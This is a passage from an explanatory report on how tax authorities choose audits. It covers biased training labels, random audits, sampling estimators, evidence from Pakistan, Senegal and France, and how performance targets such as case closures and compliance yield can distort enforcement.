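Minimizing the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) alone might produce a list of just one person, so each list also had to raise at least as much as Pakistan's actual audits in 2017. Those audits had cost taxpayers $4.35 for every dollar of net revenue. The best list found reduced this to $2.63, and raised $5.5 million instead of $3.8 million for almost the same spending. Compared with the people Pakistan actually audited, those on the list were richer business owners who claimed large deductions and often declared losses.

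Giving more weight to revenue from richer people produced a figure of $1.89. This is hard to interpret because the $4.35 for the actual audits isn't weighted this way.

The work is an early draft, and its results show that the search was incomplete. In another version, Lacoste and Farooq maximized revenue while capping spending and the MVPF, and that list scored $2.38. A list designed to minimize the MVPF should have scored at least as well. The estimates also cover only three years of deterrence, use the average cost at each tax office as the cost of every audit there, and take the burden on taxpayers from an American survey. Pakistan has not tested any of these lists in practice, so the study gives stronger evidence that an authority could write this kind of objective than that the gains would be this large.

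### Audits that find nothing and still raise money

The enforcement index in *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* starts from deterrence alone. In the model behind it, firms know the audit rule before they file. The authority audits reports of profits below a cutoff often enough that cheating there doesn't pay, and ignores reports above it. Firms with profits below the cutoff therefore report honestly, and all the others report exactly the cutoff. The index measures what the authority gains by raising it:

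index = marginal tax rate × (share of firms above the cutoff / density of firms at the cutoff)

Suppose the tax rate is 25 percent and the authority raises the cutoff for restaurants by $1,000. If 900 restaurants earn more than the new cutoff, each now reports $1,000 more, and together they pay an additional $225,000. The authority has to deter only the restaurants that fall between the old cutoff and the new one. If there are 10 of them, and a firm that gets caught pays twice the tax it evaded, auditing half is enough to deter them, so five audits bring in $225,000. For builders, the same increase might leave 100 firms above the new cutoff and 20 in between. Ten audits would then bring in $25,000, so the next audits should go to restaurants.

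In this model, every audit ends in no change because the audited firms have reported honestly. All the additional revenue comes from firms that the authority did not audit, so a manager who judged the system by its adjustments or no-change rate would shut it down.

The index also complicates the comparison between $12 and $5. If moving audits between groups changes how other taxpayers report, a difference in revenue from the people audited does not prove that the authority is spending its money badly. However, the index does not measure welfare, because it ignores what audits cost taxpayers.

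Unlike real taxpayers, the firms in the model know exactly how likely an audit is and expect the authority to catch every misstatement. In practice, authorities keep their rules secret, and many people don't recognize a letter audit when they get one. Firms that choose their own category could also pick one that faces fewer audits. A builder could register as a restaurant, for example. In the paper's numerical example, relying on such categories without checking them makes the tax gap 23 percent larger than ignoring them would.

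### Whether deterrence is too uncertain to optimize

An official could reasonably object to including indirect revenue in the objective, and prefer audit adjustments, which are flawed but at least recorded. The effect of a letter changes direction depending on when the authority sends it, for reasons no one can explain. Economic theory does not settle whether an audit should make people more or less honest. The estimates of how audited people behave later all leave out general deterrence, which is the effect of audits on everyone else. Predictions for individuals are even noisier than these estimates.

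But an authority that leaves deterrence out is in effect assuming that it is zero. Both American studies contradict that assumption for face-to-face audits, so the authority will undervalue these audits and probably conduct too few.

The tax authority may not need to predict deterrence for individual taxpayers. If deterrence adds three dollars for every dollar that an audit first collects, whoever the taxpayer is, including it multiplies the revenue from every return by four. That strengthens the case for a larger budget but leaves the ranking of returns unchanged. Deterrence changes the ranking only if its size differs between audits. The clearest evidence is for differences by audit type and timing, which the authority can estimate for large groups.

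Many decisions also need only a rough figure. The 16 audits like A are a better choice than the one audit of B as long as each letter reduces the person's later tax by less than about $98. In Beer and colleagues' sample, early letters reduced it by $198 over two years, but that sample was self-employed and most people who get a $23 audit are not, so the figure may not apply to A. The authority needs to estimate the reduction for people like A only precisely enough to tell whether it is below about $98.

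The objection is strongest against putting a predicted deterrent effect into each person's risk score, as Lacoste and Farooq do. Few authorities have a year of fully random audits to learn from, and even with one, the estimates would be hard to check. An authority has a better case for using group averages to set budgets and decide how many letters to send and visits to make. It could also reduce the uncertainty cheaply. Among cases where no refund is at stake, it could randomly choose half to receive their letters early and half late, then compare what the two groups report over the next few years.

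## Learning from past audits, and why some audits are chosen at random

A model that ranks tax returns, whether by the likelihood of an error or by the amount owed, has to learn from past audits. The labels record what auditors found, which can differ a lot from what taxpayers owed. If a builder hides $40,000 of cash income and the auditor finds $10,000 of it, the label reflects only the $10,000. If the auditor finds nothing, the builder's return enters the training data as an honest one. If nobody audits the builder, the return has no label.

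The share of unpaid tax that auditors find depends on whom the authority audits, how well people hide their income and whether they answer letters. Missing some of the tax would do little harm if this share were the same for every kind of return. If auditors always found half, for example, the authority would still rank returns in the right order.

### Results exist only for audited returns

Labels are selective when the decision a model is meant to improve also determined which past cases have a known result. A tax authority finds out what was wrong with a return only if it audits the return. If officials have rarely audited a certain kind of taxpayer, their records contain little evidence of wrongdoing by that group, and a model trained on those records can easily rate its members as low risk when they are not.

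Suppose a tax authority can carry out 100 audits a year and monitors two trades with equal numbers of taxpayers. Plumbers under-report their tax by $2,000 on average and florists by $3,000, but the staff have always thought of plumbers as the problem. In the first year they audit 10 florists, who happen to be more honest than most florists.

| | Plumbers | Florists |
|---|---|---|
| True average under-reporting | $2,000 | $3,000 |
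| Audits in year 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Average found in year 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Audits in year 2, after training on year 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Model's estimate after year 2 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

In the second year, the authority finds $2,000 per plumber, just as the model predicted. The estimate for florists stays at $1,500 because there are no new audits of florists to correct it. The authority misses about $100,000 a year, even though the model's predictions match its audit results. The search has narrowed because the authority trains its model on results from the audits it chose to do, not because taxpayers have gamed the measure, as they do in one form of Goodhart's law.

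Underestimates can last much longer than overestimates, because an overestimate leads to more audits, which reveal the error. If the 10 florists had happened to owe $4,000 each, the authority would have audited 100 florists the next year and found that the average was really $3,000.

Random audits solve this problem fairly quickly. If the authority chose 10 of its 100 audits at random, about five a year would be of florists. After two years it would have results for 20 florists, with an expected average of $2,250, and florists would move ahead of plumbers.

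The IRS trains its DIF formula only on random audits, which protects it from this loop but leaves out the results of the far more numerous operational audits. Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random results to the training data helped, so an authority may do better by using both kinds of audit.

### Unaudited firms have no known class

Some records contain confirmed cases of fraud but no confirmed cases of honesty. Researchers call the labels in such records one-sided. *Who's bogus* (2018) describes a model that used value added tax returns from Delhi to identify "bogus" firms, meaning shell companies, for physical inspection. A firm that inspectors have caught is known to be bogus, but one they have not caught may be either legitimate or a shell company that has escaped notice.

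An analyst might simply treat every firm that inspectors have not caught as legitimate. The model would then estimate

P(caught) = P(bogus) × P(caught if bogus)

If inspectors catch a third of bogus firms of every kind, each score is a third of what it should be, but the ranking is still correct. The ranking goes wrong when inspectors look harder at some kinds of firm than at others. Say they catch half of the bogus scrap dealers but only a tenth of the bogus textile traders. A scrap dealer with a 40 percent chance of being bogus then scores 20 percent, while a textile trader with an 80 percent chance scores 8 percent, so the scrap dealer gets the inspection.

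One-sided labels also distort accuracy tests, because a model that correctly flags an undetected shell company appears to have raised a false alarm. The Delhi researchers instead simulated acting on their model's recommendations and estimated that this would have recovered $40 million. The simulation used only what officials knew at a given date, because a model trained on facts discovered later would look better than it could have been at the time. A later field trial in Delhi tested the approach on real inspections.

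### Evasion that random audits miss

Choosing returns at random removes bias from audit selection, but it doesn't help auditors find hidden income. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, examined IRS random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people across most of the income distribution had under-reported 4 to 5 percent of their income. They found only 0.6 percent in the top 0.01 percent, which, taken at face value, would suggest that the richest Americans were among the most honest.

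The IRS's operational audits are evidence against that reading. They covered about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year and led auditors to recommend $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone the IRS did not audit had evaded nothing, this group would have evaded at least 1.2 percent of the tax it owed, compared with the less than 0.05 percent implied by the random audits.

Much of the undetected evasion involved foreign accounts and private businesses. From 2009, the IRS ran programs that let people disclose hidden foreign accounts, pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Before coming forward, 98 of these people had been randomly audited by auditors who checked whether they had declared their foreign accounts. The auditors had flagged fewer than five of them. The sample is small, and the true detection rate was probably somewhat higher, because people caught by a random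 audit had less reason to come forward later.

Random audits of individuals missed much of the income that private businesses failed to report. Partnerships and many smaller American companies pass their profits through to their owners, who pay the tax. When auditors examined an owner in the random program, they usually did not check whether the business had reported its own income correctly. In a separate, small program of random audits, auditors examined the companies themselves and found that they under-reported about 20 percent of their net income, roughly five times what the audits of individuals had detected.

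In the uncorrected audits, the top 1 percent accounted for 11.4 percent of all unreported income. Guyton and colleagues estimate that including foreign accounts and private businesses adds between 9 and 33 percentage points. The range is wide because nobody has enough data to say how much the audits missed.

A model trained on the uncorrected labels could treat a share in a partnership as a sign of honesty, and more random audits of the same kind would only reinforce that error. Guyton and colleagues stress that the fault lies in the audit procedures of those years, not in random audits themselves. An authority could audit fewer high-income taxpayers but examine each more thoroughly, including the businesses they own. The evidence on foreign accounts predates 2014, when foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS.

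### Silence recorded as an error

Letter audits can have the opposite fault, recording an error where there may be none. When the IRS questions an EITC claim by post, it holds the refund and gives the taxpayer 30 days to send documents. If nothing arrives, it writes again. It disallows the whole credit after about six months without a reply, and eventually does so even if the post office cannot deliver the letters.

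Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, examined about 510,000 of these audits from 2008 to 2015. Slightly more than half ended in disallowance because the letters never arrived or the taxpayer never replied. Only 20 to 24 percent had a confirmed outcome, in which the IRS accepted the claim or the taxpayer agreed in writing to lose the credit. In nearly all the others, the taxpayer sent a reply that the IRS considered insufficient and then did not contest the result. The sample left out the highest-risk returns, but outcomes were similar in the wider set of EITC letter audits.

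Most EITC audits never reach a resolution between the taxpayer and the IRS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns*. The IRS disallowed the full credit in slightly more than 90 percent of cases, so the selection looks very accurate. Some of these people had certainly made false claims and had good reason not to reply. Others may have been confused or never received the letter, and the data cannot separate the two groups.

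The researchers also trained random forests to predict how an audit would end, using only tax returns and demographic data. Among wage earners, women and people who had filed the year before were slightly less likely to end up with undelivered mail or no response. If the IRS ends up selecting people who tend not to reply, as GAO warned, more of its audits will go unanswered, and it may take this as proof that it chose well. New audits would then repeat the overestimate, unlike in the florist example, where they would have corrected it.

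Deleting the silent cases from the training data is not a good solution either, because people who answer letters are not typical of everyone who receives one. An authority could instead code silence separately and follow up a random sample of silent cases by phone or in person. The IRS's random audits often involve such personal contact, so non-response should distort their labels less.

### Collecting tax and measuring the tax gap together

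Henderson and colleagues also used their simulation, in which each method selected 600 returns a year, to test whether the same audits could both collect tax and measure under-reporting. After each year's audits, the method had to estimate the average adjustment across the whole sample, including the returns it had not audited. Multiplying that average by the number of taxpayers gives the under-reporting part of the tax gap.

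The researchers gave the models 500 facts about each return from 2006 to 2014 and ran every method 20 times, each time on a different 80 percent of the sample. Audit results arrive late, so only results from 2006 were available for choosing the 2008 audits. Every method's budget for the first two years therefore went to random audits.

Greedy selection, which always takes the returns with the highest predicted adjustments, relies on the same model's predictions to estimate the average for everyone, although most of its audits have been of returns that looked bad. The researchers' alternative, Adaptive Bin Sampling, keeps an element of chance in the selection:

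1. A random forest trained on past results predicts the adjustment for each return.
2. The authority can set aside part of its budget for the returns with the highest predictions and audit these for certain.
3. A formula converts the remaining predictions into weights without changing their order. Analysts can adjust it so that the weights are almost equal, which makes the selection close to random, or so that the riskiest returns have much larger weights.
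4. The computer sorts returns with similar weights into bins.
5. Each bin gets a probability in proportion to its average weight. Analysts can set a minimum so that no bin becomes too unlikely.
6. The computer draws a bin using these probabilities, then draws a return from that bin with equal chances for all. It repeats this until it has used up the budget.
7. Once the audits are finished, analysts estimate the average for everyone by dividing each adjustment by the chance that the return had of selection. They then retrain the model on all the results so far.

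The calculation in the last step is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Leaving aside the survey weights that the researchers also used, it is

estimated average = (1 / number of returns) × sum of (adjustment / chance of selection)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 returns are risky and owe $5,000 each, and the other 900 owe $500 each, so the true average is $950. An authority audits 50 of the risky returns and 9 of the others, chosen at random within each group. Each risky return therefore had a one-in-two chance of being audited, and each of the others had a one-in-100 chance. The plain average of the audited returns is about $4,300, far above the true figure. With the formula, each audited risky return counts twice and each of the other audited returns counts 100 times, so the estimate is exactly $950.

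The weakness shows if one of the 900 quiet returns hides $50,000. The authority has a 99 percent chance of not drawing that return, in which case the estimate is $950. If the authority does draw it, the return counts 100 times and the estimate jumps to $5,900. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimate is $999.50, the true average with this return included. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, but it has high variance, meaning the estimate from any single draw can be far off.

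The simulation showed the same trade-off. In this table, bias is the average error of the estimates, and spread is their standard deviation across runs, both as a percentage of the true figure.

| Method | Tax found over nine years | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
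| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy plus some random audits, estimate from the random audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in revenue between the first five rows could be due to chance. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore removed almost all the bias with little or no loss of revenue, but its estimates varied far more than those from greedy selection.

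In a single year, greedy selection would usually give the more accurate estimate. Its typical error, including both bias and spread, is about 19 percent, compared with 31 percent for the revenue setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling. Over several years the comparison changes, because chance errors partly cancel out. If the years are independent, averaging nine of them reduces a spread of 31 percent to about 10 percent, but it does not reduce greedy selection's bias of 16.4 percent.

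Among the methods that raised a lot of money, greedy selection with some random audits did best by this measure when the model was used to make the estimate. Its typical error was about 10 percent. Henderson and colleagues still consider it unsuitable for many official purposes, because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. US government guidelines in 2018 called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments, though later guidelines gave agencies more freedom. An authority that needs a defensible official figure has reason to prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling, though some bias might be acceptable in a quick internal estimate.

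Greedy selection's high revenue in the simulation does not show that an authority can do without random audits. Greedy selection started with 1,200 random audits, and every return it could choose came from the IRS's random sample. The model was also wrong often enough that greedy selection kept picking returns a random draw might have picked, which provided new information by accident. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental information may not be enough in a larger population.

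### The burden on honest people

A random audit covers nearly every line of the return and can fall on someone the authority has no reason to suspect. At the rates in the table, if 600 people were audited at random, about 319 of the audits would find less than $200. If Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue, chose the 600 people, the number would be about 226.

That difference partly answers the objection, because an authority can get an unbiased estimate while directing most of its audits towards returns that look wrong. Random audits also affect few people. The IRS randomly audited 14,357 of about 143 million returns for 2014, or about one in 10,000.

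Random audits may also deter people whose returns look safe, since a group that knows it will never be audited could stop complying. Henderson and colleagues did not model this and describe the evidence on deterrence as mixed. A more certain benefit is that random audits can reveal when operational audits target the wrong people. Without them, the honest plumbers in the earlier example would face needless audits year after year because nobody was checking florists.

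From 2006 to 2014, the IRS's random program covered between about 12,800 and 15,600 returns a year. Henderson and colleagues reported that it had since been shrinking and was under pressure to shrink further. Those figures are too old to show its size in 2026, but slow measurement has already left the tax-gap estimates out of date. The DIF selection formula relies on the same program, so cutting random audits saves money now but leaves both the formula and the tax-gap estimates with older data.

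### A risk score in Senegal

Some authorities have hardly any past results to learn from. In Senegal, inspectors chose all the firms to audit until 2018, when the tax administration began a large experiment with a group of economists. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) explain in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that inspectors may know things about firms that no database contains, but that letting them choose creates a risk of discrimination.

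The administration selected half of its full audits, which teams carry out at the firm's premises, from inspectors' proposals and half from the top of a risk ranking. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, the plan was to select 40 percent by each method and 20 percent at random.

To build the score in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) first merged firms' tax declarations with records from customs, government contracts and trading partners. They chose four signs of discrepancy, such as reported sales below what the other records implied, and six signs of anomaly, such as an unusually low profit margin compared with similar firms. After grouping firms by sector and size, they gave each sign points for its severity and weighted it by their own judgment of its importance. They gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly might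 only mean that a firm was badly run. Finally, they added up the points over four years of declarations, with slightly more weight on recent years.

The team preferred this formula to machine learning because inspectors could understand it and because there were few digital records of past audits to train on. The formula avoided the errors that come from training on bad labels, but its weights reflected the designers' beliefs about evasion, and the team had little evidence from past audits to test those beliefs.

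The inspectors did better. Audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion, according to Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. (An earlier version by Bachas and colleagues gave 18 points and 89 percent. A World Bank team has since verified the computations behind the revised results, as recorded in the 2026 *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues.)

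Bachas and colleagues think three things could explain the results: inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Records from third parties covered only about 28 percent of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to find evasion at firms with such records, and less likely at firms without them. The researchers also estimate that machine learning would have only moderately increased the amount of evasion detected, so replacing the hand-set weights would probably not have been enough.

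The score also had a different objective from the inspectors'. It treated low reported sales as a warning sign and measured how suspicious a firm looked compared with its peers, not how much tax an audit would bring in. Inspectors preferred big firms, where a small discrepancy can be worth more than a glaring one at a small shop. The firms they chose reported 53 percent more sales on average.

Some of the difference may come from how thoroughly the inspectors searched. They knew which cases they had not chosen, because the researchers had marked them "New methods" in the inspectors' spreadsheets. The director general told staff to take the cases in a set order, but the researchers could not enforce this, and inspectors got no extra reward for working on the marked cases. If they searched those firms less thoroughly, they would have missed more of what the firms owed. The experiment is therefore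 strong evidence about what happens when an authority gives such a score to its existing inspectors, but weaker evidence about which firms were evading more.

Senegal has had more success with algorithms in another part of its tax system. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared algorithms with officials in valuing property for tax in the capital, Dakar. The algorithms did better, and the researchers attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than to collusion with owners. According to TaxProf Blog's *IFS Working Paper* (2026), the experiment checked both sets of valuations against benchmark values from real estate assessors. No such benchmark exists for a firm's hidden sales, so the audit program could judge its score only by what inspectors found.

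## Cases closed, revenue booked and models scored for accuracy

Outside experiments like the one in Senegal, most tax authorities judge their systems by simple numbers. Managers report how many cases their staff closed, ministers announce how much money audits brought in, and analysts report how accurate a model was on past cases. These numbers affect promotions, budgets and whether a model stays in use. People therefore have reason to change which cases are selected to improve the numbers, and a reported number can become the system's objective in practice even if nobody changes the formula.

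| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out | How it can improve without more tax coming in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | Audits finished in the period | Their size, difficulty and result | Staff choose easier cases |
| Time per case | Staff hours divided by cases closed | What more hours would have found | Auditors stop at the first error |
| Revenue booked | Tax that the authority assesses, protects or expects | Whether the money arrives | Officials adopt a more generous estimate |
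| Share of audits chosen by algorithm | Where the cases came from | Whether they were worth auditing | Managers drop cases that staff proposed |
| Test-set accuracy | How well a model predicts the labels of past cases that analysts held back from training | Whether the labels are right and whether anyone acts on the predictions | Analysts predict an easier outcome |

### How a closure target favors easy cases

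Suppose an auditor has 1,600 hours a year. A simple case takes 5 hours and brings in $1,000, while a contested one takes 80 hours and brings in $40,000. The contested case is the better use of time, at $500 an hour compared with $200. But an auditor who has to close 200 cases can fit in only eight contested ones, and raising the target to 260 cuts that to four.

| Closure target | Simple cases | Contested cases | Hours per case | Tax found |
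|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 80 | $800,000 |
| 200 | 192 | 8 | 8 | $512,000 |
| 260 | 256 | 4 | 6.2 | $416,000 |

When the target rises from 200 to 260, closures go up by 30 percent and time per case falls, so the office looks more productive on both measures even though it finds 19 percent less tax.

A closure target also affects how auditors handle their cases. A dispute keeps a case open, which gives the auditor a reason to concede the point, while a case where the taxpayer never answers the letters can be closed with hardly any work. The target therefore favors auditing people who are unlikely to contest the findings, whether or not they owe the most.

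If analysts then train a model on these cases, it will rate complicated returns as not worth auditing, because auditors in a hurry find less in them.

### Enforcement quotas at the IRS

The United States has restricted the use of enforcement results as staff targets since 1988, when Congress barred the IRS from using them to evaluate its collection staff. The ban did not work well. At Senate Finance Committee hearings in September 1997, IRS employees, some behind screens, testified that managers pressured staff to produce good enforcement statistics. The acting commissioner apologized, and the agency stopped ranking its 33 district offices by their results. An internal IRS review later confirmed that managers had misused enforcement statistics.

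In the spring of 1998 the committee held more hearings and heard more dramatic allegations, including abusive raids by armed agents. GAO investigated several and found no evidence to corroborate claims that the IRS had opened criminal investigations to retaliate against particular taxpayers. The evidence for pressure over statistics was therefore stronger than the evidence for the worst alleged abuses.

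Congress responded with section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998, which covers all employees. It has three main requirements:

- The IRS may not use records of tax enforcement results to evaluate employees, or to impose or suggest production quotas or goals for them.
- It must make the fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers one of the standards by which it evaluates employees.
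- Supervisors must certify every quarter whether anyone has used enforcement results in a forbidden way.

A tax enforcement result is the outcome of an employee's judgment about whether or how to enforce the law, such as the amount assessed in an audit or the seizure of a property. The implementing regulations class the number of cases closed as outcome-neutral, since a closure doesn't show whether the taxpayer owed anything, and let the IRS use it to measure an office's work. But as the 1,600-hour example shows, a closure target can still change which taxpayers the office audits and how much tax it finds.

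TIGTA must check compliance with section 1204 every year, most recently in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025). These audits have mostly found scattered violations, such as an appraisal that mentions enforcement results, rather than a return to organized quotas. But they rely heavily on written records, and a manager who applies pressure in conversation may leave none.

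Section 1204 limits how the IRS evaluates employees and sets goals for them, so it does not stop the agency from building an algorithm that maximizes revenue. The regulations also expressly allow the IRS to use enforcement results when it develops criteria for selecting cases. The IRS may therefore use a model to rank returns by the tax an audit would bring in, although managers may not tell an auditor to bring in that amount.

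Suppose an auditor sees a predicted adjustment of $12,000 for a case, and the audit finds nothing. If the manager asks for an explanation every time this happens, the auditor will soon treat the prediction as a goal. The law covers goals that the IRS suggests as well as those it imposes, so this practice might well break it, even though the model itself is lawful.

### Compliance yield in the United Kingdom

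HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, measures its enforcement by "compliance yield". HMRC's *Definitions for metrics used in the performance report* (2026) describes this as an estimate of the revenue that the country would have lost without HMRC's compliance work and changes in policy to address non-compliance. The total for the year to March 2025 was £48.0 billion, with these components:

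| Component | What it covers | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash expected | Additional tax, interest and penalties from past non-compliance that HMRC expects to collect | £14.2 billion |
| Revenue loss prevented | Money that HMRC stopped from leaving, for example by refusing a false refund claim | £9.5 billion |
| Future revenue benefit | Additional tax that people will pay later because HMRC dealt with their non-compliance | £4.8 billion |
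| Upstream yield | Losses that HMRC prevented before they occurred, through education, reminders, closed loopholes and deterrence | About £19.5 billion |

Cash expected makes up only 30 percent of the total and is itself a forecast. HMRC reduces it by 10 percent in some circumstances to allow for money it may never collect, for example because a business becomes insolvent after the check. The upstream share grew from 34 to 41 percent in one year, according to HMRC's technical note on the measure.

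Counting prevention has real advantages. A measure that counts only audit adjustments gives an authority no credit for a clearer form that stops people making the mistake in the first place. The growth in upstream yield also matches a change in strategy, since the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025) notes that HMRC is focusing more on preventing non-compliance. (The National Audit Office, or NAO, audits the British government for Parliament.)

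HMRC itself estimates the yield by which others judge it. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, says in *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) that HMRC reported a yield of £50.2 billion in the year to March 2026, against a target of £50.4 billion. *The best spent money in Whitehall?*, from TaxWatch, a charity that scrutinizes tax compliance, found that £8.2 billion of that yield came from the assumed deterrent effect of HMRC's victories in court. Raising that estimate by only 2.5 percent would have closed the £0.2 billion gap. HMRC reported a miss, so there is no sign that it adjusted the estimate to hit the target. But outsiders would find such an adjustment hard to detect because, as TaxWatch points out, it is unclear exactly how HMRC measures these future effects.

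The NAO raised a similar concern in 2014, in a passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *The NAO agrees with me* (2014). It criticized HMRC for not making clear enough that only some of the yield was revenue in the same year, and for publishing too little about its methods. The blog's conclusion that HMRC had "pretty much made it up" goes well beyond what the NAO found. HMRC now publishes the components of yield separately, which partly answers the NAO's criticism.

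More recently, according to TaxWatch's *Big corporates* (2026), the NAO's February 2026 report on large businesses found that their compliance yield had doubled in three years and treated the rise as evidence of good performance. However, yield can rise either because HMRC catches more of the non-compliance that exists or because there is more of it to catch. The NAO had made this point in May 2025 about wealthy individuals, whose yield had more than doubled.

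The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* gives a clean opinion on HMRC's statement of the taxes it collects. That opinion doesn't cover compliance yield, which is a performance estimate and not an entry in the statement.

According to its report on 2024–25, HMRC sets the target to be consistent with official economic forecasts, which assume a stable tax gap. But if non-compliance grows faster than forecast, HMRC could meet the target while the tax gap widens.

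The main risk for anyone choosing audits is that compliance yield adds together amounts of very different reliability. A manager deciding whether to pay for more auditors or more reminder letters would be comparing tax that named people owe with tax that a model estimates unnamed people would otherwise have underpaid. The letters could still be the better choice, but the manager couldn't tell that from the total.

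### France and the share of audits chosen by data mining

The French government aimed to use data mining to select half of all tax audits by 2022. Such a target measures how much an authority uses a tool, so the authority can meet it even if the tool doesn't find more tax.

Data mining has accounted for a much larger share of audits than of the money they bring in. Hetzel's written question to the finance minister, *Organisation du contrôle fiscal*, cited official figures for 2020 showing that data mining selected 32.5 percent of audits, which produced only about 10 percent of the additional tax, or €794 million. In 2023 the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, put the shares at 44 percent of audits and less than 14 percent of tax and penalties, according to a speaker in the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Audits chosen by officials brought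 in nearly five times as much on average as those selected by data mining.

Those shares show how the target could go wrong. Suppose data mining chose 440 of 1,000 audits and officials chose the other 560. The tax administration could raise data mining's share to the 50 percent target in two ways. It could cancel 120 of the officials' audits, since 440 is half of 880. Revenue would then fall by about 18 percent if the canceled audits were of average value for that group. Or it could add 120 data-mining audits, which would raise revenue by about 4 percent if they were as productive as the existing ones.

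The gap in revenue doesn't prove that the algorithm's selections are poor. Data mining may supply more of the quick checks of small firms and individuals, while officials pick a few large companies whose audits take months. If an audit chosen by data mining costs less than a fifth as much as one chosen by officials, it could bring in more per euro spent. A fair test would compare audits of the same type and cost.

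The results have also improved. In 2025 data mining led to demands for more than €2.8 billion in tax and penalties, according to the official *Bilan du contrôle fiscal 2025* (2026). The 2020 figure was €794 million, but it appears to leave out penalties. Auditors notified taxpayers of €17.1 billion in tax and penalties in 2025. The €2.8 billion is 16 percent of that, but this probably understates data mining's share, because some of the tax in a notice never becomes a demand for payment.

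The same document shows how much one case can move a national total. Including refunds that the administration refused to pay, tax audits contributed €25.5 billion to public finances in 2025, €5.5 billion more than the year before. Refund claims from a single company accounted for €4.85 billion. The 27 percent increase therefore had almost nothing to do with how well the administration selected its other audits.

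France also lacks an estimate of its tax gap. The Cour des comptes (2025) concluded that without one, nobody can rigorously assess how effective the country's initiatives against fraud have been. The share of audits chosen by algorithm is therefore one of the few numbers that officials can report with confidence, which may be part of its appeal.

A more useful target would limit the algorithm to cases where it improves on what officials already do. In Italy, researchers estimated that replacing the least productive 10 percent of audits with cases selected by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by 38 percent. The estimate appears in *Intelligent taxation and AI*, from the International Growth Centre, a research center that works with governments in developing countries.

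### Paying tax collectors for revenue in Pakistan

The best evidence on rewarding revenue directly comes from a property tax experiment. Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux*, worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to change how it paid its collectors. The province had 482 tax areas, each with a three-person team and between 2,000 and 10,000 properties. The researchers randomly chose 218 of them for one of three bonus schemes, which ran for up to two years, and used others as a control group. With the bonuses, many collectors earned at least twice their basic pay.

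| Scheme | How the team earned its bonus | Current-year tax revenue compared with the control group, by the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20 to 40 percent of everything it collected above a benchmark based on past years | About 16 percent higher |
| Revenue plus | The same, with a bonus or deduction of about three-quarters of basic pay, depending on how the team ranked for taxpayer satisfaction and accurate assessments | About 8 percent higher |
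| Flexible bonus | A committee of senior officials ranked the teams on a wider set of criteria | About 4 percent higher, which could be due to chance |

The researchers surveyed more than 16,000 taxpayers and found little sign that the revenue scheme had made service or accuracy worse, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured work suggests it should have. The revenue-plus scheme did slightly better on satisfaction but raised much less money. The flexible bonus did no better on anything the researchers measured, and perceptions of the department's quality were worse under it than in the control group.

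In areas with bonuses, owners whose properties had not been reassessed reported a going rate for bribes that was 594 rupees (about $6), or roughly 32 percent, higher than in areas without bonuses. They also said that people paid bribes more often. Most of these owners paid no more tax than before.

Khan and colleagues explain this with a model of bargaining. Suppose an owner owes $100 in tax, and a collector can reduce the bill to zero. Cheating carries a risk worth $20 to the collector and $30 to the owner, so the collector will accept any bribe above $20 and the owner will pay up to $70. If they split the difference, the bribe is $45. If the government then offers the collector 10 percent of the tax collected, cheating also means giving up a $10 bonus. The collector now wants at least $30, so the bribe rises to $50 and the government still receives nothing.

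For another owner, the risks might be worth $45 to the collector and $50 to the owner. Without a bonus they can agree on any bribe between $45 and $50. With the bonus, the collector wants at least $55, which is more than the owner will pay, so they can't agree and the government gets its $100. In general, collusion ends when

bonus rate + collector's risk + owner's risk > 1

with each risk measured per dollar of tax evaded.

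The survey fits this pattern. A small number of owners received new, accurate assessments, paid much more tax and did not report higher bribes. Reassessed properties in the bonus areas were especially valuable and accounted for most of the additional revenue. The provincial accounts would have shown only this success, but the survey also revealed that many other owners faced demands for larger bribes.

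A tax authority elsewhere should not expect the same results from paying auditors bonuses. Punjab's collectors often already knew which properties had been undervalued, and a bonus gave them a reason to reveal it. An auditor who has to work out what a business earned has less to reveal. But the two broader schemes gave up revenue for little or no measurable improvement in service, which weakens the idea that adding criteria to a target always makes it safer.

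### An accurate model that did not raise enforcement

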